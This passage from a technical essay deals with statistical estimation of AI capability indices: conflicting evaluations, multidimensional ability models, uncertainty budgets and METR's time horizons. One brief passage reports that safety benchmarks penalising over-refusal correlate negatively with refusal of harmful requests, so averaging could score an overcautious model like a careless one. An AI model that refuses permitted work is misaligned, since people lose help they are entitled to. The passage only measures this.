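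How wide Epoch's intervals should be depends on what they are used to estimate. They are probably somewhat too narrow for performance on benchmarks like those in the index, and they could be far too narrow for capability at office work. In the invented example, the benchmarks' error more than doubles, from 1.95 to 4.5, once we allow for a fault that they share and the work test doesn't have.

### Checking the data and testing the gap

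Plain mistakes are worth checking for before changing the statistical model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark. In another Epoch test, a hosting service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's open model performed the same at all three effort levels.

The outside measurement needs the same scrutiny. In METR's study, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 35 points. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 24 points, so nearly a third of the apparent conflict came from the maintainers' strictness.

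Checking a result is always reasonable, but evaluators tend to check the ones that surprise them. If every correction moves the estimate towards what they expected, they have probably been checking selectively. They can guard against this by also auditing some unsurprising results.

If the gap survives, the next step is to compare it with the size that the stated errors predict. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, generalise a method called node-splitting, which they apply to estimates of HIV prevalence and the severity of influenza. It divides the evidence into two groups, estimates the unknown from each group separately and computes the posterior distribution of the difference, δ. The conflict p-value is

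c = 2 × min(P(δ ≤ 0), 1 − P(δ ≤ 0))

A small c means strong conflict. In the example, the benchmarks give 149.1 and the work test gives 141. The difference is 8.1 with an error of √(1.95² + 3²) = 3.6, or 2.3 standard deviations, so c is 0.02. The two groups have to be separate, because comparing the work test with the combined estimate of 146.7 would use the work test's result twice and shrink the difference to 5.7.

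A p-value of 0.02 is a good reason to investigate a single planned comparison, but a poor reason if it is the smallest of many p-values. Checking each of the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's index at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average, and at least one with a probability of 88% if the checks were independent. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to about 0.001.

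Conversely, two evaluations can pass the test and still disagree. With errors of 2.1 and 5.0, ARC-AGI and WeirdML would fail at the 5% level only if they differed by more than 10.6 points. The test also doesn't identify which source is faulty. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) notes that node-splitting can target a particular place in a model but makes little use of statistics that could describe the conflict there.

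### Shared terms and heavy tails

A shared term makes sense when several sources have a plausible common cause of error, such as one harness or one style of marking. Its size matters a great deal, as the example shows:

| Treatment of the three readings | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 146.7 | 1.6 |
| Shared benchmark error of 2 | 145.4 | 2.0 |
| Shared benchmark error of 4 | 143.5 | 2.5 |
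| Shared benchmark error of 8 | 142.0 | 2.8 |
| Work test alone | 141.0 | 3.0 |

One model provides only one gap, which is far too little to estimate the size of the shared error, so evaluators should estimate it from earlier models that have both kinds of result. They should not choose a size just large enough to make the conflict disappear, because a larger shared error raises the p-value whatever the real cause. A shared error of 4, for example, raises it from 0.02 to 0.13. If the earlier models' gaps average well above zero, most of the error is a constant offset, and evaluators should subtract that offset before using the shared term for the remaining variation. METR's maintainers were stricter than the automatic tests on average, so a shared error centred on zero would leave the estimates too high.

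A badly chosen size for the shared term will show up when later models are tested. The 90% intervals will miss more than a tenth of the new outside results (after allowing for those results' own errors) if the term is too small, and almost none of them if it is too large.

*Heavy-tailed errors* suit a different problem, the occasional reading that is badly wrong for a reason specific to it, such as a crashed run or a leaked answer key. A bell curve gives an error of four standard deviations or more a probability of about 1 in 16,000, so one such reading pulls the estimate a long way toward it. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice, an error of at least four times the scale has a probability of about 1 in 60. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) says that heavy-tailed priors should give similar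 results to the light-tailed priors they replace when there is no conflict. Ideally, heavy-tailed error distributions should also give similar results to a bell curve when the readings don't conflict.

If the work test has t-distributed errors with a scale of 3 and the benchmarks keep their independent bell curves, the estimate is 147.6, compared with 146.7 before. If the work test had read 131 instead of 141, bell curves would have given 143.7, while the heavy-tailed version would have given about 148, close to the 149.1 from the benchmarks alone. The work test's reading counts for less the further it is from the others. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) establishes robustness to outliers for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors in straight-line models. The curves in AI evaluation are more complex, so it would be sensible to check by simulation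 that they show the same robustness.

The drawback of heavy tails is that they favour whichever sources agree with one another. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) describes an outlier as a source of information that conflicts with others, but conflict alone doesn't show which source is right. If the benchmarks share a fault, the work test will look like the outlier although it is the better measurement. In the example, heavy tails move the estimate up by about a point, whereas the shared error of 4 moves it down by three. Evaluators can recognise that heavy tails were the wrong choice when the same source loses weight for one model after another and always differs from the others in the same direction, a pattern that independent accidents wouldn't produce.

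### Reporting two estimates

Sometimes two evaluations disagree because they measure different abilities, and both are right. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an index value of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with 166 overall. A company choosing a model for programming would be better off using the software engineering value than an average.

For the invented model, evaluators would report two estimates, 149 for benchmark-style tasks and 141 for office work, each with its own error. Two estimates make sense when the gap is larger than the errors explain, remains after evaluators have looked for mistakes, and varies from model to model in a way that fits what the tests require. If the gap is about eight points for every model, the second number adds only a constant, and one estimate with an offset would be enough. If evaluators report one number when two are needed, models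 with the same overall estimate will do consistently better or worse than predicted on one kind of task.

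## Deciding whether one capability score is enough

A single posterior has a clear meaning only if there is a single capability to estimate. If the invented model from the previous section has separate abilities for benchmark-style tasks and office work, its combined estimate of 146.7 describes neither. Adding more office tests would also lower the estimate, even though neither ability had changed.

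The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found a larger mismatch when it added human test-takers to Epoch's index. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to a capability of about 164 on Epoch's curve, well above GPT-5's 150. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models do well on the science questions and badly on ARC-AGI's puzzles. If a single capability determined scores, whoever was ahead on one benchmark would be ahead on all of them, apart from noise, so no index value fits both human results.

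### Skills that add up and skills that don't

A multidimensional logistic model gives each test-taker several abilities:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are abilities, and d sets the benchmark's difficulty. The *loadings*, a₁ and a₂, are the abilities' weights on that benchmark. A science quiz might have a loading of 1.5 on knowledge and 0.1 on puzzle-solving, so an extra unit of knowledge would raise the log-odds of the score by 1.5 and an extra unit of puzzle-solving would raise them by 0.1. With one ability, the formula reduces to Epoch's curve, and the loading is the slope.

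This model is *compensatory*, because the abilities add up and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Some tasks don't work like that. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which requires both fractions and equations, in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (2025). A *non-compensatory* model multiplies a separate curve for each skill:

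expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))

where b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties for the two skills. Suppose all the loadings are 1 and all the difficulties 0. A specialist with abilities of 3 and −1 and an all-rounder with 1 and 1 both score 88% in the compensatory model. In the non-compensatory model, the specialist scores 26% and the all-rounder 53%.

Choosing the wrong model form distorts estimates most for test-takers with uneven skills. If a test requires every skill but the fitted model adds them up, the results look similar on average, but the estimate of a specialist's stronger skill is much too low. Tamano and colleagues explain that the additive model lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, so it predicts success on questions the specialist fails. Fitting the model to those failures lowers the estimate of the stronger skill.

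Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared both forms on 1,040 planning problems, using eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They measured the average log loss on held-out answers, which is lower when the statistical model gives a higher probability to what happened. It was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two that add up and 0.325 with two that are both necessary. With only the additive form, one ability would have seemed nearly enough. Using four abilities lowered the loss only to 0.319. The language models got better at checking single actions and their immediate effects with size and longer reasoning, but hardly improved at working out which situations are reachable.

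### Four axes, with people as test-takers

In September 2026, the Policy Lab published a version of Epoch's index with four abilities. It is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. All loadings are positive, and each benchmark has a guessing floor. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of domain experts, and each reasoning-effort setting of an AI model counts as a separate test-taker. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that load almost entirely on it.

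| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and the visual test VPCT | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and the WMDP biology and chemistry tests | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
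| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old, saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody had run the newest models on these tests |

The best AI model's lead over experts in science probably reflects recall of a wide range of facts more than research ability. On the WMDP chemistry test, the model scores 81% and chemistry experts score 43%. All the comparisons date from the end of August 2026, so they leave out models released since.

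Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. That is too little to settle what the axes are, because different abilities and loadings can make identical predictions. With two abilities,

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = a₁(θ₁ + θ₂) + (a₂ − a₁)θ₂

A statistical model whose first ability is "puzzles" predicts the same scores as one whose first ability is "puzzles plus science", provided the loadings change to match. Requiring positive loadings rules out some of these rearrangements but not all.

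The lab therefore added two priors. One is a strict ordering of the human groups, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The other is a softer assumption that each release in a model family improves on the last, and by more after a longer gap. The data can override this second prior. With neither prior, or with the human ordering alone, some runs of the fit found one set of axes and others found another. The runs agreed on the axes only with both priors. Runs of a three-axis version disagreed even with both.

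To compare the versions, the lab left out one score at a time and added up the log-probabilities that each version assigned to the omitted scores. The total was higher with four axes than with one by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Removing the two priors lowered the four-axis total by only about 107, so most of the gain comes from the extra axes.

Only about 50 of the scores come from people, which suggests that the extra axes also help to predict AI models' results. But the test was fairly easy, because a missing score is often close to the same AI model's score at another effort setting, which a flexible statistical model can exploit. The result also doesn't show that strengths make up for weaknesses, because the lab's non-compensatory version never converged.

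Even with both priors, four of the ten final runs reached a different solution from the other six. The two solutions had the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but the minority solution placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence. It also placed 18 older or smaller AI models differently. In the six majority runs, the best AI models were probably above the average person in fluid intelligence, and in the other four they were below. The solution a run reaches depends partly on where it starts, so the split doesn't mean that the majority solution has a 60% probability. Better human measurements would help more than extra runs, particularly on the agentic axis, where the lab has only a few.

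### What a single index misses among AI models

The case for one index is much stronger when the data include only models and no people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variance. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, whether or not the tests measure the same ability.

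In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of professional and agentic work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data came from a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores.

Zhu tested for groups of benchmarks that vary together. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, or 79% of the total. The second accounted for as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, less than the 1.57 that random data of the same size can produce. Under a rule fixed in advance, this meant there was only one factor, and adjusting the scores for release date did not change that. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

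In the predictive test, however, three factors did slightly better than a single average. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. With three factors, the mean squared error was lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The two results are compatible, because a second factor can be too weak to distinguish from noise in 96 cases and still improve predictions slightly.

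However, the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by at least as much, so the gain isn't evidence of a separate economic ability. The gain also depended on the regression method, which Zhu had not fixed in advance. The factors helped with linear methods but made predictions worse with decision trees, which were less accurate to begin with. The number of factors mattered less, as any number from two to five helped with the linear method. The size of the remaining error seems more important for users. Even with three factors, a typical prediction missed by 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for the simple average.

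Some of the differences between models that a single index misses come from developers' priorities. Epoch AI analysed benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, filling in missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Epoch AI called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it; GPT-5 scored lowest. This second component had its largest positive weights on The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37), two suites of agent tasks, and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

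This pattern can change within a few releases. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI reported that Claude models still did better on software than their general index implied, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of that index in maths. An index that summarises many abilities well while developers improve them together can become less accurate once a developer specialises.

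Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had enough data to compare six possible structures in *AI Cartography*. They used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, and preferred a structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. In held-out data, this structure gave correct answers a higher predicted probability than wrong ones 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general ability alone. A structure with six correlated abilities reached only 73%, even though it fitted the correlations in the data slightly better than a single ability did. Fitting better but predicting worse is a sign of overfitting.

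Two models with identical benchmark scores can have different abilities. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, adjusting for who submitted them and how they were trained. Their ranking largely matched the leaderboard, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of theirs.

A single score can be a much worse summary of results outside general capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that eight safety benchmarks, taken by 134 models, measure three abilities, and that one factor explains only 47% of the variance. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test that penalizes refusing harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging these tests could give an overcautious model and a careless one the same score.

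### Choosing how many scores to report

A compromise is to keep the general scale but calculate separate scores for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from the maths or software benchmarks alone. A model with a general value of 155 and a maths value of 160 does as well on maths as expected of a model with a general value of 160. Epoch chooses the benchmarks for each domain, so separate dimensions of capability don't have to be inferred from the data. The drawback is that every domain has the same overall rate of progress by construction, so the scores can't show whether maths is improving faster than software.

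Domain scores can also be very noisy, because Epoch publishes one for any model with results on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Epoch estimates the uncertainty partly by resampling a model's results, and when there are only two, half the resamples contain the same result twice.

According to NCME's *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), an exam subscore adds value only if it predicts a parallel version of itself better than the total score does. Suppose random error makes up 30% of the variance in a maths score, so the score accounts for 70% of the variance in true maths ability. If the general index correlates at 0.9 with that ability, it accounts for 81% and is the better predictor. At a correlation of 0.8 it accounts for 64%, and the maths score is better. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* cites a review that found subscores in large American exams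 were more often useless than useful.

Whether one AI capability score is enough should depend on the decision it will inform. One overall score is enough to track the overall pace of progress or shortlist models, and a domain score is enough for work in a single domain. But if a job needs several skills at once, a high average doesn't show that a model can do it, so evaluators should estimate each essential skill separately or, better, test the whole job.

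The data then limit how many abilities evaluators can estimate. Each axis needs several unsaturated benchmarks with results for the models under comparison, which the legacy axis lacked. Evaluators also need many models to tell similar abilities apart. With 29 models, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) could not rule out weak subject-specific abilities on Humanity's Last Exam. Estimation runs from different starting points should also agree on the quantity that matters for the decision, even if they disagree on other quantities.

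Evaluators should use a single capability score unless extra axes improve predictions of results held out of the fit. The held-out results should resemble the ones the decision depends on. To test predictions for a new kind of work, evaluators should hold out a whole benchmark, and to test predictions for the next release, they should hold out the newest models. If the decision depends on a skill that the data can't support as a separate axis, evaluators can still use the single score, but with a much wider interval. Even if the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the skill, the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is 44% of the skill's standard deviation across models.

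## Carrying every source of error into the result

Every capability score that evaluators report needs an uncertainty interval. Seven kinds of error can affect the score, and the interval often leaves some of them out.

1. Sampling of tasks. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and another selection would give a different score.
2. Repeated runs. A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.
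3. Human reference data. Completion times and ratings from people are measurements too, often from only two or three people.
4. Benchmark parameters. The difficulty and slope of each curve are estimates.
5. Shared error. A faulty test harness, for example, can distort several evaluations at once.
6. Choice of statistical model. Another curve might fit the same scores equally well and give a different capability.
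7. The scale itself. One point, or one doubling, may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere.

### What point estimates leave out

The imaginary model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI had a capability reading of 149.9, with an error of 2.1. That error covered only the scatter of scores, because the calculation treated the benchmark's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21 as exact. Suppose they have standard deviations of 2 and 0.03. An error in the difficulty moves the reading by the same amount. A small error in the slope is multiplied by ln(s / (1 − s)) / α², which is 21.4 here, so an error of 0.03 moves the reading by about 0.6. If the three errors are independent, the total is

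√(2.1² + 2² + 0.6²) = 3.0

The 90% interval grows from 146.4–153.4 to 145.0–154.8. If 3.0 is the right error, the narrower interval would contain the true capability only about 76% of the time.

An error in the slope matters more the further a model's ability is from the benchmark's difficulty. At a score of 50% it has no effect, but at 97% an error of 0.03 would move the reading by 2.4 points. Slope errors therefore affect estimates for the strongest models most.

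The general rule is that the variance of an estimate has two parts:

Var(C) = average of Var(C | parameters) + Var(average of C | parameters)

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the benchmark parameters. The second is how much the estimate moves as those parameters vary over their plausible values. Using point estimates for the parameters leaves out the second part, which is about half of the total in this example.

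### Posterior draws

Adding squared errors by hand becomes impractical with dozens of benchmarks, and it fails when errors are lopsided or related. Posterior draws, the sets of plausible values that a Bayesian model produces, avoid both problems. In one draw, ARC-AGI might have a difficulty of 147.0 and a slope of 0.19, and the AI's expected score might be 75%, which gives a capability of 152.8. Another draw might have values of 143.9, 0.24 and 68%, which give a capability of 147.0. Calculating any later quantity in every draw gives a range of results, and their spread is the uncertainty of that quantity.

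The other errors can enter the result in the same way. Each draw uses a single value for a shared error and applies it to every benchmark that error affects. Each draw also uses new plausible values for human completion times. To account for uncertainty about which statistical model to use, one can pool draws from several models, giving more weight to those that better predict held-out results.

Using draws also lets shared errors cancel when we compare models. Suppose a second AI model scores 60% on ARC-AGI, for a reading of 147.3, which is 2.6 points below the first model's. If the benchmark is harder than we thought, both models are more capable than we thought, so the difficulty error cancels when we subtract one reading from the other. Subtracting within each draw gives a difference with an error of 2.9 and a probability of about 81% that the first model is more capable. If we had only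 the two final estimates, with errors of 3.0 and 2.8, and treated those errors as independent, we would get an error of 4.1 and a probability of about 74%.

The effect on rare outcomes can be much larger. If the error increases from 2.1 to 3.0 and the estimate stays the same, the probability that the first model's capability exceeds 155 rises more than fivefold, from 0.8% to 4.4%.

### METR's time horizon

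METR's time horizon is a good example to follow through the whole list because several people have reanalysed the data, accounting for different sources of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI model completes with a probability of 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and the model is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

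Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of the test suite, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

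METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each model separately:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β governs how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the benchmark curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

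The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6. Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) warns in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that a model's 80% horizon may fall when it does better on tasks it can solve only 20% of the time.

The intervals come from a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The computer randomly draws as many families as there are in the original set (about 80), with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The resamples do a similar job to posterior draws, but they vary only the tasks and attempts, while the human times and the shape of the curve stay fixed. METR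 also runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model. Comparing two models would require refitting both on the same resampled tasks, because otherwise the uncertainty from task selection would be counted twice.

These intervals can be wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few tasks long enough for such a model to fail, so a resample that omits some of them barely constrains the far end of the curve. Measured human times for long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, it had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

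In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues provide data for fitting the far end of the curve. However, their estimated lengths are noisier than measured ones, so some of the error comes from the human reference data instead of the sampling of tasks. The update's appendices cover a modelling method called MCI. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially in the updated results.

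### How much depends on the curve

In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which refits the same data in about ten other ways. The note followed a mistake in METR's analysis, in which a penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Another weakness of the standard logistic curve is that careless failures on short tasks can raise the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. A steep curve makes success on a one-minute task almost certain, so even a few careless failures make it fit the data badly. These failures therefore lead to a shallower fitted curve, which also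 stays higher on very long tasks, where there is little data to correct it.

The alternatives included curves with thicker tails, a ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate, and flexible curves with no fixed formula. For recent AI models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, though most results stayed inside the published intervals. When METR predicted each family of tasks from the others, a version in which all AI models share one slope predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

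The choice of tasks made an even larger difference for Opus 4.6. Using only the private tasks lowered its horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding five public tasks on optimising machine-learning code, which this model is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so a handful of tasks can evidently change the horizon by hours without leaking into training.

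In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the more basic assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in two ways. The first replaces the straight line from log human time to difficulty with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can only rise. The second is an item-response model in which each task's difficulty can also differ from the curve's prediction, and tasks in the same family tend to be hard or easy together.

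With both methods, estimated difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For AI models with horizons in the flat region, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

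To test the methods, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both methods did better than a straight-line version on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AI models in the middle of the range, while the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree here, as they did on GAIA. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be unanimous (all passes or all failures), but 83% are. The item-response model therefore gives less weight to tasks with many runs.

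For 80% horizons, the choice of statistical model can matter more than any other source of error. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR had reported about 15 minutes. But a statistician who works with METR replied that his own, similar Bayesian model gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model counted noise in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Until this is settled, an 80% horizon needs a much wider interval than a 50% one.

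### Human times with their own errors

The time a task takes a person is a proxy for its difficulty. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates fall within a factor of 4. METR expects this noise to inflate the time horizons of the strongest AI models. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones listed are mostly overestimates, so a model that solves a task listed at 30 hours may have solved one that takes 15.

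METR tested this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contains could increase the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

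*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in human completion times through to the time horizons and their doubling time. It covers tasks that only a few people completed and tasks that nobody did. Including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

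The two figures differ so much because random errors average out. METR estimates that a single person's time is off by a factor of about 2.2, or 0.78 in natural logarithms. If a hundred tasks each had an independent error of that size, their average would be off by only 0.78 / √100, or about 8%. But if the people METR hires are all slower than the experts of interest, every task's time is too long by the same factor, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. METR says its times probably are too long, because the people it hires know much less about a task's context than someone doing similar work in their job.

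METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled and gave up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's best guess for noisy task lengths would lower the frontier horizons by about 30%. The two corrections would nearly cancel if applied one after the other. Applying only one would make the estimate look more careful but could make it less accurate.

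The table puts these results on a common scale to give a rough error budget for a 50% horizon. Errors in a horizon multiply, so the table combines the logarithms of the factors in the same way as the ARC-AGI errors. This calculation treats each factor as the edge of a 95% interval and assumes the errors are independent.

| Source of error | Factor in either direction | In METR's bootstrap interval? |
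|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks, and repeated runs | 2.0 | Yes |
| Random error in human times | 1.5 | No |
| Choice of success curve | 1.5 | No |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | No |
| All of these together | 3.4 | |

The first factor is METR's own summary of its intervals. The second is the factor needed to widen those intervals by 14%, and the third corresponds to the largest reduction among METR's alternative curves. With all three factors, a 4-hour horizon would have an interval of about 1.2 to 14 hours, compared with 2 to 8 hours from the bootstrap alone. Treating the systematic error as a 95% limit is a guess, and without that error the total factor would be 2.5. Collecting better human times would therefore narrow the interval more than any refinement of the curve.

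### When trends are safer than levels

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, even where the horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3. The reason is simple arithmetic. If all the human times are too long by the same factor k, then

ln(true horizon) = ln(measured horizon) − ln k

Subtracting a constant on the log scale lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. For example, growth from 1 hour to 4 is two doublings, and so is growth from 26 minutes to 104. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The interval is somewhat too narrow because Moss treats the human times as known, but an error that scaled all those times by the same factor would not change the estimate.

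An error that grows with the length of the task does change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, but this can't be tested with the public data. Suppose the time estimates for the 1-hour tasks are right, but the "16-hour" tasks would have taken the typical expert 32 hours. Progress from the 1-hour tasks to the longer ones would then be five doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of 4.3 months would become 3.4 months.

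The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found also distorts the trend. An AI model whose ability rises steadily will pass quickly from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, then appear to slow down. After rescaling, METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the two researchers' estimates of time horizons. METR's plot may therefore track ability better than task length, and a constant doubling time on it doesn't guarantee that the length of feasible tasks doubles at a constant rate.

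Estimates of levels are sometimes more reliable than forecasts. Moss fitted four shapes of trend to the same data, and all four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates of past horizons, but their forecasts differed. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 (95% credible interval). With accelerating growth, it does so between July 2028 and March 2032. Each interval assumes that its own trend shape is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which shape to use. Pooling draws from the two shapes with equal weight would include that uncertainty, and the resulting interval would cover most of both ranges.

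A change in the trend is even harder to estimate, because the slope over a short recent period can be uncertain even when recent capability levels are well known. If AI models come out at a steady rate, the error in a fitted slope is proportional to 1 / T^1.5, where T is the length of the period. A slope fitted to one year of releases therefore has about five times the error of one fitted to three years.

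### How much faster capability is rising at Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before depends on such a change. The estimate is the ratio of a recent rate of improvement to an earlier one, so an error in either rate affects it.

In an invented example, a company's models improved by 10 points a year on some index over three years, with an error of 1, and then by 20 points in the latest year, with an error of 5. To carry both errors into the estimate of acceleration, the analyst samples both rates in each draw and divides the recent rate by the earlier one. The ratio is centred on 2, with a 90% interval from about 1.2 to 3.0. It is above 1 in about 97% of the draws, so the evidence for some acceleration would be strong, but the evidence that the rate of progress had doubled would be much weaker.

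That interval still depends on one way of analysing the benchmarks. Lorica pointed out that METR's actual estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Treating that range as a second, independent 90% interval and combining it with the invented one would give a range of roughly 1 to 4. This is not a correction of METR's estimate, because its sampling errors may be smaller than the invented ones. The choice of analysis can evidently matter as much as the noise in the scores, and an interval from any single analysis would leave out that uncertainty.

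A uniform error in the scale would not change the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier one. If every point on the index were worth 5% more capability than assumed, both rates would rise by 5%. But if points near the top were worth more or less than the others, only the recent rate would change. An estimate of acceleration is therefore unusually sensitive to the assumption that the scale has equal units, because it compares progress on different parts of the scale.

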